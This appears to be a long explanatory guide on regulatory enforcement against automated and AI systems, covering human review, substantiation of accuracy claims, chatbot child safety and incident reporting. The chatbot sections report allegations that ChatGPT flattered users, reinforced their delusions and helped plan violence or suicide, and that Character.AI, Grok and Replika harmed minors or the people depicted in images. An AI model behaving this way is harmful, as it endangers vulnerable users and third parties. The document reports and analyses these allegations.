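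Three years later the Garante fined Foodinho again, this time €5 million, for unlawfully using the data of more than 35,000 couriers. Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024) records that Foodinho sent couriers standard messages when it blocked or deactivated their accounts. The GDPR Enforcement Tracker shows that the Garante again cited the provision on human intervention. The Garante also banned Foodinho from using couriers' biometric data.

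Foodinho paid a reduced fine and obtained 90 more days to make the changes, which it called technically complex, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre. It did not contest the order, so no court has tested the Garante's findings, but they show that an authority will return to check whether a company has built the review it was told to build.

Human review on this scale need not be expensive. If Foodinho blocked one courier in a hundred each month (an invented rate), it would have about 350 cases to review. At 20 minutes each, they would take around 117 hours, less than one full-time employee works in a month. The difficult part is probably giving that employee the information to judge each block, such as the courier's delivery records and the reason for the block, and a way to reverse it.

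### Hamburg: refusals that nobody could explain

A financial company in Hamburg used an algorithm to reject several customers' credit card applications, with no human involved, although the customers had good credit. When they asked why, the company did not properly explain. The city's data protection authority, the HmbBfDI, announced a €492,000 fine against the company in September 2025 in its interim report on the year's fines, *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025).

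The authority objected to how the company treated customers' rights, not to the use of an algorithm itself. Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information* (2025) adds that the EU's AI Act matters to companies that use AI output in decisions. A lender that cannot explain why its model refused an applicant cannot review the refusal either. An employee who saw a good credit record and the word "declined" could only guess which was wrong.

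### What makes a review meaningful

Reviewers need enough time to disagree with the system. Foodstuffs' trial produced 1,742 alerts in 25 stores over 213 days, or about one per store every three days, so staff had time to check each one against the camera footage. The company had planned for this by keeping the watchlists short and the threshold high. If a system produces 200 alerts a day for two employees, a rule requiring them to verify each one is unrealistic, and the company should change the system before it blames the staff.

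Staff also need information beyond the system's verdict. Shop staff need two clear pictures and training in how to compare them. Someone reviewing a decision about a courier or a loan applicant needs the underlying records and the factors that led to the decision. Confident labels are harmful because a reviewer who reads "93% accuracy" may stop checking. Webster called this the "computer says yes" risk and gave it as a reason for the higher threshold.

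A second reviewer adds little if they can see what the first one decided. If each employee wrongly confirms one false alert in ten, two who judge separately will both be wrong about once in a hundred, so with 500 false alerts, staff would wrongly approach about 5 people. If the second reviewer always agrees with the first, they would wrongly approach 50. Foodstuffs requires two people to confirm each alert, and a company that copies this rule should also require each of them to decide before they talk.

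Reviewers have authority when they can stop an action without penalty or extra work. Foodstuffs' rule that nobody acts on an unconfirmed match lets reviewers stop the action, but managers determine whether they can do so freely. If employees have to justify in writing each decision to overrule the system but not each decision to agree with it, most will learn to agree.

An outsider can judge these controls from the record of how often staff overrule the system. In the Foodstuffs trial, staff declined to confirm about 31 percent of alerts, which is good evidence that they were not confirming alerts automatically. A low figure is harder to interpret, because staff who overrule 2 percent of alerts may have an excellent system or may have stopped checking. A company can find out which by mixing in alerts it knows to be wrong, made with volunteers' faces so that no shopper is at risk. Rejecting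 38 of 40 such alerts would show that the checks work, while rejecting only 6 would show that they don't, regardless of the written procedure.

Companies also need to test the decisions in which staff overrule the system, which Earnest allegedly did not do. Staff may overrule it more readily for some people than for others, and a company can detect this only if it records each decision and the reason for it.

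### Telling real review from a rubber stamp

Someone who has to judge a company's human review can ask for evidence on the following points:

- **A "no" stops the action.** At Foodstuffs, nothing happens unless two employees confirm the match.
- **The workload leaves time to check.** Divide the number of alerts by the number of reviewers. Foodstuffs' stores averaged one alert every three days.
- **Everyone who reviews has been trained first.** Foodstuffs withholds access until training is complete. Bunnings trained six people, and the tribunal found its governance inadequate.
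- **People go on the list because of evidence.** Kmart's staff could flag a customer on suspicion alone.
- **Every alert has an outcome and a name beside it.** Foodstuffs' stores left unclear or incomplete notes on 104 alerts in the trial, so nobody can say how often the checks failed.
- **Staff sometimes overrule the system, and the company knows how often.** Foodstuffs' staff did not confirm 534 of 1,742 alerts.
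- **The company compares errors and staff responses between groups.** Webster demanded this of Foodstuffs for skin tone.
- **The written procedure matches what staff do.** Webster told Foodstuffs to correct its documents before it made the system permanent, and Bunnings had no documented assessment to correct.
- **The company can tell people why it decided against them.** The Hamburg lender could not do so properly when customers asked.
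- **People can reach someone with the power to reverse the decision.** Foodinho's couriers had no procedure for this in 2021, and the Garante cited the same right against the company again in 2024.

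## Having evidence for what is claimed about the product

A company can test its system, train its staff and still break the law in its advertising. In the US, a company must have evidence for a factual claim about its product before it makes the claim, a duty lawyers call substantiation. Foodstuffs called its matching threshold an accuracy level of 93 percent, and a US company that advertised its system that way would need evidence of that accuracy.

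In US federal law, the duty to have evidence for product claims follows from the ban on deception in Section 5 of the FTC Act. Under a policy the FTC issued in 1984, a company needs support for every reasonable reading of its advertisement, including implied claims. The company must have this evidence when the advertisement appears, so a test result obtained after a complaint comes too late. The evidence must also support the full scope of the claim and come from conditions like those in which customers use the product.

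The duty extends beyond product advertisements. Zweifel-Keegan points out in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that the FTC can also hold leading AI developers to the safety commitments they make in public.

### "Zero bias" at IntelliVision

IntelliVision sells facial recognition software to manufacturers. Its parent company built the software into a home security system and a smart-home panel, which residents unlock by scanning their faces. In December 2024 the FTC alleged that four of IntelliVision's claims were false, misleading or unsupported: that the software was among the most accurate on the market, that it had been trained on millions of faces, that it had "zero gender or racial bias", and that a photo or video could not fool it.

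The FTC said IntelliVision's software did not rank among the 100 best algorithms tested by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency. It also said the company had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people and then generated variants of the same images. The rates of wrong matches and missed matches differed substantially by race and sex.

Ferguson supported the bias charge in a statement printed with the FTC's *IntelliVision Technologies Corp.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024), though he did not accept that unequal error rates are the only or best definition of bias. Other definitions might consider what the developers intended, or how hard they tried to avoid artificial differences. But IntelliVision had not defined bias, so it had to be able to support every reasonable definition, and a reasonable customer could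 take "zero bias" to mean equal error rates.

A vendor can avoid this problem by publishing its test results instead of a general claim. "In a test of 4,000 people, the software wrongly rejected 1.1 percent of women and 0.9 percent of men" is a weaker advertisement than "zero bias", but its meaning is clear and the vendor can prove it.

IntelliVision neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The FTC made the order final in January 2025. It lasts 20 years and required no payment. Under the order, the company may make claims about accuracy or bias only if it has "competent and reliable testing" when it makes them, a standard that closely matches the one for scientific evidence in the Rite Aid order. Each later violation could cost the company up to $51,744.

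The FTC's order also requires IntelliVision to keep records of each test, including the dates, methods and results, any changes made to the images, and the demographic information collected. It must record the number of images and the number of different people separately, so it can no longer present images of 100,000 people as millions of faces. The company must also keep any test, analysis or customer complaint that casts doubt on a claim for five years after it last makes that claim. Keeping only the favourable results would breach the order even if the advertised claim were true.

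### Claims that went further than the tests

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged in September 2024 that the company had never tested whether the service's output matched the work of a human lawyer, and had not hired any lawyers. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to warn people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the limits of its legal features. The order, final since early 2025, bars it from claiming that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence to support the claim.

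A company that compares its product to a professional needs to test it against professionals. DoNotPay could have asked several lawyers to draft the same letters and complaints as its chatbot, and had other lawyers grade all the drafts without knowing who wrote them. The test would also have had to cover each kind of work mentioned in the advertisements, since writing a good parking appeal is little evidence that the chatbot can handle a lawsuit for assault.

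Workado advertised that its AI Content Detector, which estimates whether a person or a machine wrote a text, was 98 percent accurate. The FTC alleged in April 2025 that independent testing had found it was 53 percent accurate on general content. Random guessing would average 50 percent on a test with equal numbers of human and machine texts.

The gap probably came from the training data. Workado said it had developed the detector using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but DiResta reports that the FTC said the company had trained or fine-tuned the model mainly to classify academic writing. Even 98 percent accuracy on student essays would not have supported a claim about blog posts. The final order forbids accuracy claims without reliable evidence and requires Workado to keep that evidence, tell eligible customers about the settlement and report to the FTC.

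Evolv said its AI scanners, used in hundreds of schools, would detect all weapons and ignore harmless belongings, which is hard to do at the same time. The FTC alleged in November 2024 that a scanner had missed a seven-inch knife, which a student then used to stab another student. After officials raised the sensitivity, the false alarm rate rose to 50 percent.

Any detector with an adjustable threshold has a trade-off between catching more weapons and raising fewer false alarms. A vendor can truthfully report a high detection rate at one setting and a low false alarm rate at another, though no customer can have both at once. A school should therefore ask for both rates at the setting it will use. The settlement barred Evolv from misrepresenting its scanners' ability to detect weapons or avoid false alarms, and it gave certain schools the option to cancel their contracts. Evolv said the case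 was about past marketing language, not about whether its scanners work.

### How many checks a tiny error rate needs

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises patients' records for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. A hallucination is a statement the AI invents, such as an allergy that is not in the record. In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement after concluding that the company's figures were likely inaccurate and may have misled hospitals. Pieces denied breaking the law and paid no penalty.

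A short calculation gives the number of error-free checks needed to support a figure like this. Suppose that a system's true error rate is *p*, and that reviewers check *n* cases chosen at random. The chance that one case is correct is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all of them are correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Now find the error rate at which a perfect result would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

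If reviewers find no errors in *n* cases, the company can say with 95 percent confidence that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*. This limit is the rate *p* at which the chance of finding no errors, (1 − *p*)^*n*, is 5 percent. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small error rates, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

The table assumes that a clinician needs five minutes to compare a summary with the patient's record.

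| Summaries checked, no errors found | Error rate the result supports | Clinician time |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | below 1 in 100 | 25 hours |
| 3,000 | below 1 in 1,000 | 250 hours |
| 30,000 | below 1 in 10,000 | 2,500 hours |
| 300,000 | below 1 in 100,000 | 25,000 hours |

Pieces would thus need about 300,000 summaries with no severe errors to support its claim, or roughly 14 years of work for one full-time clinician. If the reviewers find one error, the limit rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and they would need about 474,000 summaries. The same arithmetic applies to modest claims. The energy supplier in the earlier specimen assessment found one wrong answer in 200 debt questions. Its test cannot rule out an error rate of 2.4 percent, so it would not support an advertised accuracy of 99.5 percent.

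The rule assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they notice only half, they need twice as many cases. A company could have another AI system do most of the checking, but would then have to test that checker, for example by planting 200 invented severe errors in real summaries. If the checker finds all 200, its miss rate is below about 3/200, or 1.5 percent, and the company would need only about 5,000 summaries on top of the 300,000. This works only if the planted errors resemble the real ones, and a checker built on the model that writes the summaries may well overlook the mistakes that model tends to make.

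The checks must also be independent of each other. The company learns less from ten summaries of the same patient's stay than from summaries of ten patients' stays, just as IntelliVision learned less from variants of a face than it would have from new faces.

A severe error rate of "1 per 100,000" might refer to summaries or to single statements within them. If a summary contains 50 statements, one severe error per 100,000 statements is about one per 2,000 summaries. A hospital that produces 1,000 summaries a day would then see a severe error about every two days, compared with about every 100 days if the rate refers to summaries. A company can also lower the rate by defining "severe" narrowly.

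The Texas settlement deals with this ambiguity. For five years, if Pieces advertises such a figure, it must either explain what the figure means and how the company calculated it, or hire an independent auditor to measure the product's performance. It must also tell customers about known or reasonably knowable harmful uses. The terms set no minimum number of checks, but a hospital that knows the definition and the sample size can work out for itself how well the checks support the figure. It should also ask which version of the software the company tested, because results from an earlier version are weak evidence about the current one.

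### Air AI and Cox Media Group

Regulators can bring some cases without statistics. In 2026 the FTC settled with Air AI, which sold conversational AI to entrepreneurs and small businesses. The FTC alleged that the company had made false claims about likely earnings, refunds and the product's performance. The proposed order bans Air AI and its operators from selling business opportunities and includes an $18 million judgment.

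Cox Media Group and two smaller firms advertised "Active Listening", an AI service that would supposedly target advertisements using conversations picked up by people's devices. According to DiResta, the FTC alleged that the service used no voice data and consisted of email lists bought from data brokers and resold at a markup. It also alleged that the firms falsely said consumers had agreed to the listening. Cox agreed to pay $880,000 and the other two firms $25,000 each. Anyone in marketing could have discovered this by asking the people who ran the service how it worked.

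### The FTC's proposed statement on steering

An AI company also makes an implied claim about its system's objective. The FTC's draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, released on 1 July 2026, treats this claim as a possible source of deception.

Because AI companies have marketed their systems as giving the best answer the technology allows, the FTC concludes that users reasonably expect accuracy unless told otherwise. The law firm Steptoe notes that the agency cites one developer's finding that, over 90 percent of the time, users accept answers without checking them further. If a company secretly steers its system towards another goal, the FTC thinks it is probably deceiving users, whether it does so to promote its own politics, avoid a public row or comply with a state law.

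In the FTC's view, a hallucination does not by itself violate Section 5, because it results from the limits of the technology rather than a choice. But a company may deceive customers if it misstates how often hallucinations happen, so the draft would not have protected a company that claimed an unsupported hallucination rate.

The FTC offers disclosure as a defence. A company can change what users expect by telling them, truthfully and clearly, that its system puts certain goals ahead of their requests. A line in the terms of service is not enough. Steptoe says the FTC's draft gives little guidance on what would be enough, and reads it as calling for prominent and persistent notices.

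Disclosure may work badly for some products. In *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (Techdirt, 2026), Keith Fentonmiller gives the example of Truthly, a chatbot that announces its Catholic outlook and also promises to tell the truth. Users might not know how to reconcile the two, so the notice could fail the FTC's own standards. He also argues that what the FTC calls steering is editing, which the First Amendment protects, and that the agency has not identified any deceived consumers. His constitutional argument seems strong for a chatbot's answers about religion or politics, but it is much weaker for a credit score, which few people would consider editorial opinion.

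In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, Sayyed (2026) agrees that people who rely on AI for important decisions deserve to know if it pursues materially different goals from the ones they expect, but he thinks other parts of the proposed statement depart significantly from the FTC's established approach.

### State laws against biased decisions

The draft would matter most where a state holds companies responsible for biased AI. Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required companies to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to assess high-risk systems before using them, but the state replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. According to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026), the new law starts on 1 January 2027. It drops the impact assessments and applies Colorado's existing discrimination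 laws to automated decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. Deployers must notify people beforehand and, after an adverse decision, offer them a chance to correct their data and get a human review. Violations can cost up to $20,000 each.

The FTC says that even the new law raises many of the same concerns, because the threat of liability pressures developers to alter their models' outputs. It also argues that Section 5 may override such laws. In a passage quoted by Reed Smith, it says that a state law requiring a company to deceive its customers "obviously conflicts" with a federal law protecting them from deception.

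The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026), responding for 20 states and the District of Columbia, argued that no model is neutral to begin with, because developers shape its outputs by choosing the data and tuning the system. If the data underrepresents some people, the states argued, correcting for this makes the model more accurate. They added that customers expect a product to comply with the law, so a hiring tool that illegally rejects older applicants is not what an employer thought it was buying. They also pointed out that Section 5 contains no clause overriding state law, and that only Congress or the courts can decide that it preempts state law. The NCLC's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, a release by consumer lawyers, says the draft contradicts more than a decade of research on AI systems.

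Both sides generalise too much about accuracy. A lender might have 1,000 applicants in each of two groups, with 900 in each who would repay. Its model wrongly rejects 50 of those 900 in the first group and 200 in the second, because it was trained on few records from the second group. Better data that cuts the 200 to 50 would remove 150 mistakes and most of the bias, as the states would predict.

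Now suppose that 950 applicants would repay in one group and 850 in the other, and that the model identifies every one of them correctly. If the lender approves 900 from each group, it must turn away 50 people who would have repaid and lend to 50 who will not. Equalizing the numbers causes 100 mistakes, and a bank that bought the model as a pure predictor of repayment would have reason to complain if nobody had told it about the adjustment. Massachusetts is therefore wrong to say that such changes never reduce accuracy. But the FTC's argument depends on state laws pushing companies towards this second kind of change, and Colorado's new law, as Arnold & Porter describes it, sets no such quota.

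In 2024 Ferguson held IntelliVision responsible for saying that its software was unbiased when its error rates differed between groups. In 2026 his agency proposed to hold companies responsible for changing their models' answers without disclosing it. A developer should satisfy both positions if it measures such differences, corrects them and publishes what it did. Arnold & Porter likewise advises developers to be able to show that they changed a model's outputs for legitimate reasons that they had disclosed.

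The FTC reported that both of its commissioners voted to seek comments on the draft. The comment period closed on 31 July, and no final version appears to have followed by early December. Even a final version would be guidance, which BCLP (2026) describes as normally the least binding kind of document an agency issues. No court has accepted the argument about state law.

For now, a deployer in Colorado has to prepare for the state law. The notice it must give before an automated decision is a natural place for the disclosure the FTC wants. A lender could write: "Our model predicts whether you will repay. We do not use the college you attended, even where it would improve the prediction." Customers would know about a choice that affects their score, whichever authority turns out to be right.

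## Protecting children and other people a chatbot can harm

A company that calls its chatbot safe needs evidence for that claim too, and children and adults in distress have the most to lose if the claim is wrong. Few authorities have explained which safeguards they consider sufficient. Italy's Garante has come closest, in a decision against Luka, the maker of the companion chatbot Replika. The cases over Grok, ChatGPT and Character.AI mostly date from 2026 and are still investigations and complaints. They show what authorities object to and what companies offer in response, but not what a court would accept.

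### Replika: a service for adults that never asked for an age

Luka, a US company, promotes its Replika chatbot as a way to calm anxiety and improve mood, and lets users set it up as a friend, therapist, romantic partner or mentor. After journalists reported on their tests of the app, the Garante provisionally barred Luka from using the data of people in Italy (*Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023*). Luka then blocked access from the country.

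The Garante set out its findings two years later in *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025). On the day of the block, Luka asked new users for a name, an email address and their gender, but not their age. The company said Replika was only for adults, yet its privacy policy merely discouraged children under 13. The chatbot kept talking to users who said they were minors, and some of its replies were plainly unsuitable for them.

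The GDPR does not specify how a chatbot company must check ages, so the Garante relied on the principle that a company may use only the data it needs, and a service for adults does not need children's data. It also found that Luka had failed to build protection for children into the product. The Garante dropped a charge about children's consent because Luka did not offer them the service. A company that excludes minors in its terms may therefore avoid the rules on children's consent, but it has to make a real effort to keep minors out. The Garante added that companies must check ages even though Europe has no agreed standard for doing so.

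The Garante fined Luka €5 million, as announced in *AI: Il Garante sanziona la società che gestisce il chatbot "Replika"* (2025). The decision is weaker evidence of the diligence regulators accept than most GDPR fines are, because Luka did not answer the formal charges or ask for a hearing. Luka has since challenged the decision in court, and no ruling appears to be public.

The fine on OpenAI was overturned because the case belonged in Ireland. Luka had also claimed an EU base, in the Netherlands, but it gave the Garante neither the name nor the address of a Dutch company, so the same argument looks much harder for Luka to win.

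### The fixes that failed a simple test

In June 2023 the Garante suspended the block on several conditions. Luka had to ask for a date of birth on every registration page and stop rejected users from immediately trying another date. It also had to plan how to keep out minors, possibly by analysing their language, and let users report inappropriate replies. In July Luka said it had done all this. It had made rejected users wait 24 hours before trying another date, which it enforced by recognising the account and placing a cookie in the browser.

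The Garante then checked the live product and found that:

- users could change their date of birth after registering, so a child who had lied at first could later enter the true date and keep using Replika;
- the waiting period did not work in a private browser window, where a rejected user could register at once with another email address, even an invented one;
- the software reacted only when users stated outright that they were under 18, and then simply asked them to confirm that they were over 18.

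Luka could have found these failings in an afternoon, without technical skill. The last is the most serious, because the app invited children who had just given their real age to lie about it. In March 2023, Luka had told the Garante that it was working on a better system that would lock out likely minors until it had stronger proof of their age.

The Garante ordered Luka to repair the age checks within 30 days. It required nothing more on the legal basis for using data, because Luka had added one for each use to its privacy policy. It also welcomed the button for reporting replies, although it could not tell what Luka did with the reports. A company with such a button should log what it does about each report.

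A deployer can run a similar check with adult testers who play 15-year-olds. The tester states the age in 100 conversations, mentions a school year or an exam in another 100, and complains about a parent's rules in a third 100. The company counts how often the chatbot keeps treating the tester as an adult. By the 3/*n* rule used earlier for hallucination rates, no failures in 100 conversations would support a failure rate below 3 percent for that kind of clue. Replika would probably have passed some of the conversations in which the tester stated the age and failed nearly all the others.

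### What each kind of age check is worth

| Method | What regulators have made of it | How a child gets past it | Cost in privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declared birthday | The Garante required it of Luka in 2023 and faulted the way it worked in 2025 | By typing an earlier year | Low: one date |
| Inference from language or behaviour | The Garante suggested it as a second check and faulted Luka for barely using it. Snap's accepted risk assessment used the lower of stated and estimated age | By writing like an adult | High if software reads intimate conversations |
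| Payment card | Luka offered it for a paid "romantic" version; the Garante's findings do not mention it | By using a parent's card | Medium: ties a named person to the service |
| Identity document | The Garante did not order Luka to use one | By borrowing a document | Highest: a breach could expose names together with conversations |

Asking users for their birthday is thus the minimum, and no authority in these cases has called it sufficient. Age checks were also among the changes that let ChatGPT return to Italy in 2023. The principle the Garante used against Luka also limits how strict these checks can be, since a company that demands a passport from every user collects a lot of data it may not need.

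Inferring users' ages can reduce the number of people a company asks for documents, though the software makes mistakes. Suppose that a chatbot has a million users, 50,000 of them under 18, and that the software recognises 80 percent of the minors and wrongly flags 5 percent of the adults. It flags 40,000 minors and 47,500 adults. If the company asks only the flagged users for a document, it asks 87,500 people, more than half of them adults, instead of a million.

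It could ask even fewer users for proof of age by moving flagged users to a version for teenagers and asking only those who want to leave it. Adults flagged by mistake would lose some features but would not have to prove their age. The software would still miss 10,000 minors, so the adult version also needs safeguards that work without knowing anyone's age.

### Grok and the photographs of real people

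The harm in the Grok cases fell mainly on people who were not using the chatbot. xAI, now part of SpaceX under the name SpaceXSI, owns Grok, which is available on the social network X. According to a Virginia lawsuit, the company opened image generation and editing to all users in December 2025. Users could then ask Grok to undress the person in an ordinary photograph. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* lists women, celebrities, politicians and reportedly minors among the targets. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, gives a figure of 23,000 or more for the images of child sexual abuse that users made and spread on X.

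Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, opened an investigation of X in January 2026. It can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that X responded to questions by pointing to a statement that warned users of consequences for prompting Grok to make illegal content. The European Commission is also investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create for society. Vergnolle argues that this duty should have helped to prevent the scandal and sees the investigation as a test of whether the EU can enforce its existing rules. A separate EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in early December.

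xAI's main answers have been tighter protections and action against users. In July it sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, the first such suit it had brought, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. The protections had a poor reception. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) describes an investigation that still found explicit images on Grok in June.

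On 23 November Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, X and SpaceXSI under their consumer protection laws. Virginia alleges that the companies removed industry-standard safeguards and marketed a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity, so that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature". SpaceXSI replied that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that it closes accounts or calls the police where appropriate (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). The suits are days old, and Vergnolle still treated the Commission's case as undecided on 3 December.

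Whatever the courts decide, a tool can refuse to undress or sexualise any real person in an uploaded photograph, a safeguard that does not depend on guessing anyone's age. A developer can test that refusal before launch with adult volunteers' own photographs, using both blunt requests and indirect ones such as "put her in something see-through". Punishing users afterwards does little for the person in the picture, who may not know the image exists until strangers have seen it.

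### The state suits over ChatGPT

On 14 October 2026 Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in its own courts. According to Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they are following a consumer protection strategy that won $942 million from Meta. Florida had been the first state to sue, in June, and British Columbia followed in September.

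The eight states allege that OpenAI built ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that people would trust it. They allege that it then reinforced users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped them plan violence, including mass shootings. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) also reports the allegation that it coached people to kill themselves. The missing safeguards therefore mostly concern how the chatbot behaves in conversation: whether it challenges a delusion, declines to act as a doctor and stops when someone talks about suicide or an attack. The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

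OpenAI answered that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", such as parental controls, break reminders and models adjusted for age, and that no system can be perfect. It had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stricter limits, in August 2026. This is only a partial answer, because parental controls do nothing for an adult whose delusions the chatbot encourages, and a feature introduced that month is little evidence of what OpenAI did before then. The Garante judged Luka by what it had in place on the day of the block and treated later improvements separately.

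The complaints remain allegations. The states sued in eight separate courts, so OpenAI could win in one and lose in another on much the same facts.

### Character.AI and safeguards that a buyer could remove

Character.AI's users talk to invented characters, some of which present themselves as therapists or doctors. A 2024 lawsuit over a child's death alleged that the chatbots had reinforced the child's suicidal thoughts, and several states then began investigating. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Two days later, 40 attorneys general told the court what any sale would have to address.

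Character.AI had already restricted what minors could do, but the states were not satisfied. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) lists their objections: the limits were incomplete, nothing compelled the company to keep them, and a buyer could reverse them. This explains why an authority may insist on an order even when a company has already changed its product. The states' filing was a notice reserving their rights, not a finding that the limits had failed.

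The company also planned to auction users' private chats on 1 December. It has more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns*, 2026). The true share is probably higher, since children have a reason to give a false age. Forty-two attorneys general objected to the sale. *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only disclosed bidder had existed for one day when the company picked it. Oregon had already obtained a court-appointed monitor to review the proposed sale (Oregon Department of Justice, *Keeping Kids Safe*, 2026).

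### Failed safeguards and harmful designs

SpaceXSI blames bad actors, and OpenAI says that no system is perfect. Both replies imply that a safeguard failed to stop harm the company meant to prevent. The states allege that the companies built products that cause harm when they work as intended. A better filter can fix a weak safeguard, but fixing a harmful design may require the company to remove a feature or retrain the model.

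Replika shows both problems. A child who typed a false birthday in a private window got past a safeguard that Luka had meant to work. Before the block, however, Luka offered a romantic partner to anyone with an email address, with no safeguard to get past. It later changed the design by no longer offering sexually explicit conversations to new users.

The evidence against Grok is harder to assess. The marketing alone does not prove Virginia's case, because a "spicy mode" that draws nude pictures of invented adults is not in itself a tool for making fake nudes of classmates. The claim that the companies removed standard safeguards would be much stronger if proven, and the companies' own records should settle it by showing which controls earlier versions had, who removed them and the reason given. The Rytr dissenters argued that a toolmaker is responsible for its customers' deception only if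 it knows or should know of it. That defence might help xAI with the first images, but it gets weaker with every month after January.

With ChatGPT the alleged victims are often the users, so OpenAI cannot always blame a third person for misusing the product. Filters also work badly against a chatbot's excessive agreement with its users. Luka trained its filters to recognise phrases about self-harm, insults or murder, and then to change the subject or offer help. A user who is convinced that the neighbours are spying on him may use none of those phrases.

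A company can look for this problem by testing long conversations. Testers play someone with a growing delusion over 40 messages, and clinicians mark whether the chatbot supports the belief after 5, 20 and 40 messages. If it does so in 4 percent of conversations after 5 messages and 30 percent after 40 (invented figures), the company has found a fault in how the model behaves, and adding words to a blocklist will not fix it.

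### What the FTC asked companies to document

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children and teenagers from chatbots that act as companions: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It did so under a power to carry out studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose, so the orders accuse nobody and set no standard. They are still the best available guide to the file that a US regulator would ask for. The FTC wanted to know how each company:

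- makes money from users' engagement;
- processes what users type and generates the replies;
- develops and approves characters;
- measures, tests and monitors harm before and after launch, and reduces it, especially for children;
- tells users and parents about the product's features, intended audience, risks and use of data;
- enforces its own rules, including age limits;
- uses or shares personal information from conversations.

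A safety team is least likely to be able to answer the question about engagement, because the people responsible for growth usually have the answer. Suppose a company changes its chatbot to end each reply with a personal question, and average use rises from 30 to 40 minutes a day. The file should show whether anyone also checked how the change affected users under 18, conversations after midnight and messages about self-harm, and who decided to keep it. If the file records only the increase in use, an attorney general can easily argue that the company chose engagement over safety.

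## Recording incidents and reporting them in full

Even a company with good tests and trained staff will probably have to explain a serious failure to a regulator one day. Authorities judge that explanation separately from the failure. Driverless cars are the best-documented example, because US regulators require prompt crash reports and one company, Cruise, published a detailed account of how its reports went wrong.

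### The crash in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco, and then fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, which General Motors (GM) controlled. The Cruise car braked but struck her, ran over her and stopped. It then moved off and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 mph.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to examine the car's behaviour and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine the company's. Cruise filed both reports with a state regulator (Cruise, 2024). Exponent concluded that the car might not have been able to avoid hitting the woman, and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too.

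A software error caused the dragging. The car misclassified the collision as a side impact, so it pulled over as programmed. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. Because of a mislabelled map, the car also failed to recognise that it was already in the outermost lane. Exponent thought an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and checked before driving on.

### What Cruise knew and what regulators heard

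A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood that showed how far the car had moved. At 3:45 am an engineer described the dragging in Cruise's internal chat, and more than 100 employees had heard about it before the company briefed officials later that day.

Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise staff planned to play a 45-second video of the whole event and let it "speak for itself". In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably prevented officials from seeing it properly. At the briefing for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, an engineer paused the video at the moment of impact and never resumed it. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud, though Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that afternoon.

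Accounts of two other conversations conflict. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, says the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. Quinn Emanuel thought Cruise had probably tried to play the whole video, but a forensic review could not establish which file staff had used. Cruise employees also said the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger services, had declined their offer of the video. But in a sworn statement filed with the CPUC (2023), a CPUC analyst said the Cruise employee who phoned her had not shown or offered her any video.

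The written reports are easier to judge. NHTSA requires one within a day, covering "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", and an update on the tenth day. A paralegal prepared both, and neither mentioned the dragging. Before filing the second, he asked colleagues for any news. One replied that there was none, meaning no news of the woman's condition, and the paralegal reported that nothing had changed. There is no sign that a lawyer checked that report. Cruise first described the dragging to NHTSA in writing on 3 November, after GM urged it to.

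### Separate consequences for the crash and the reports

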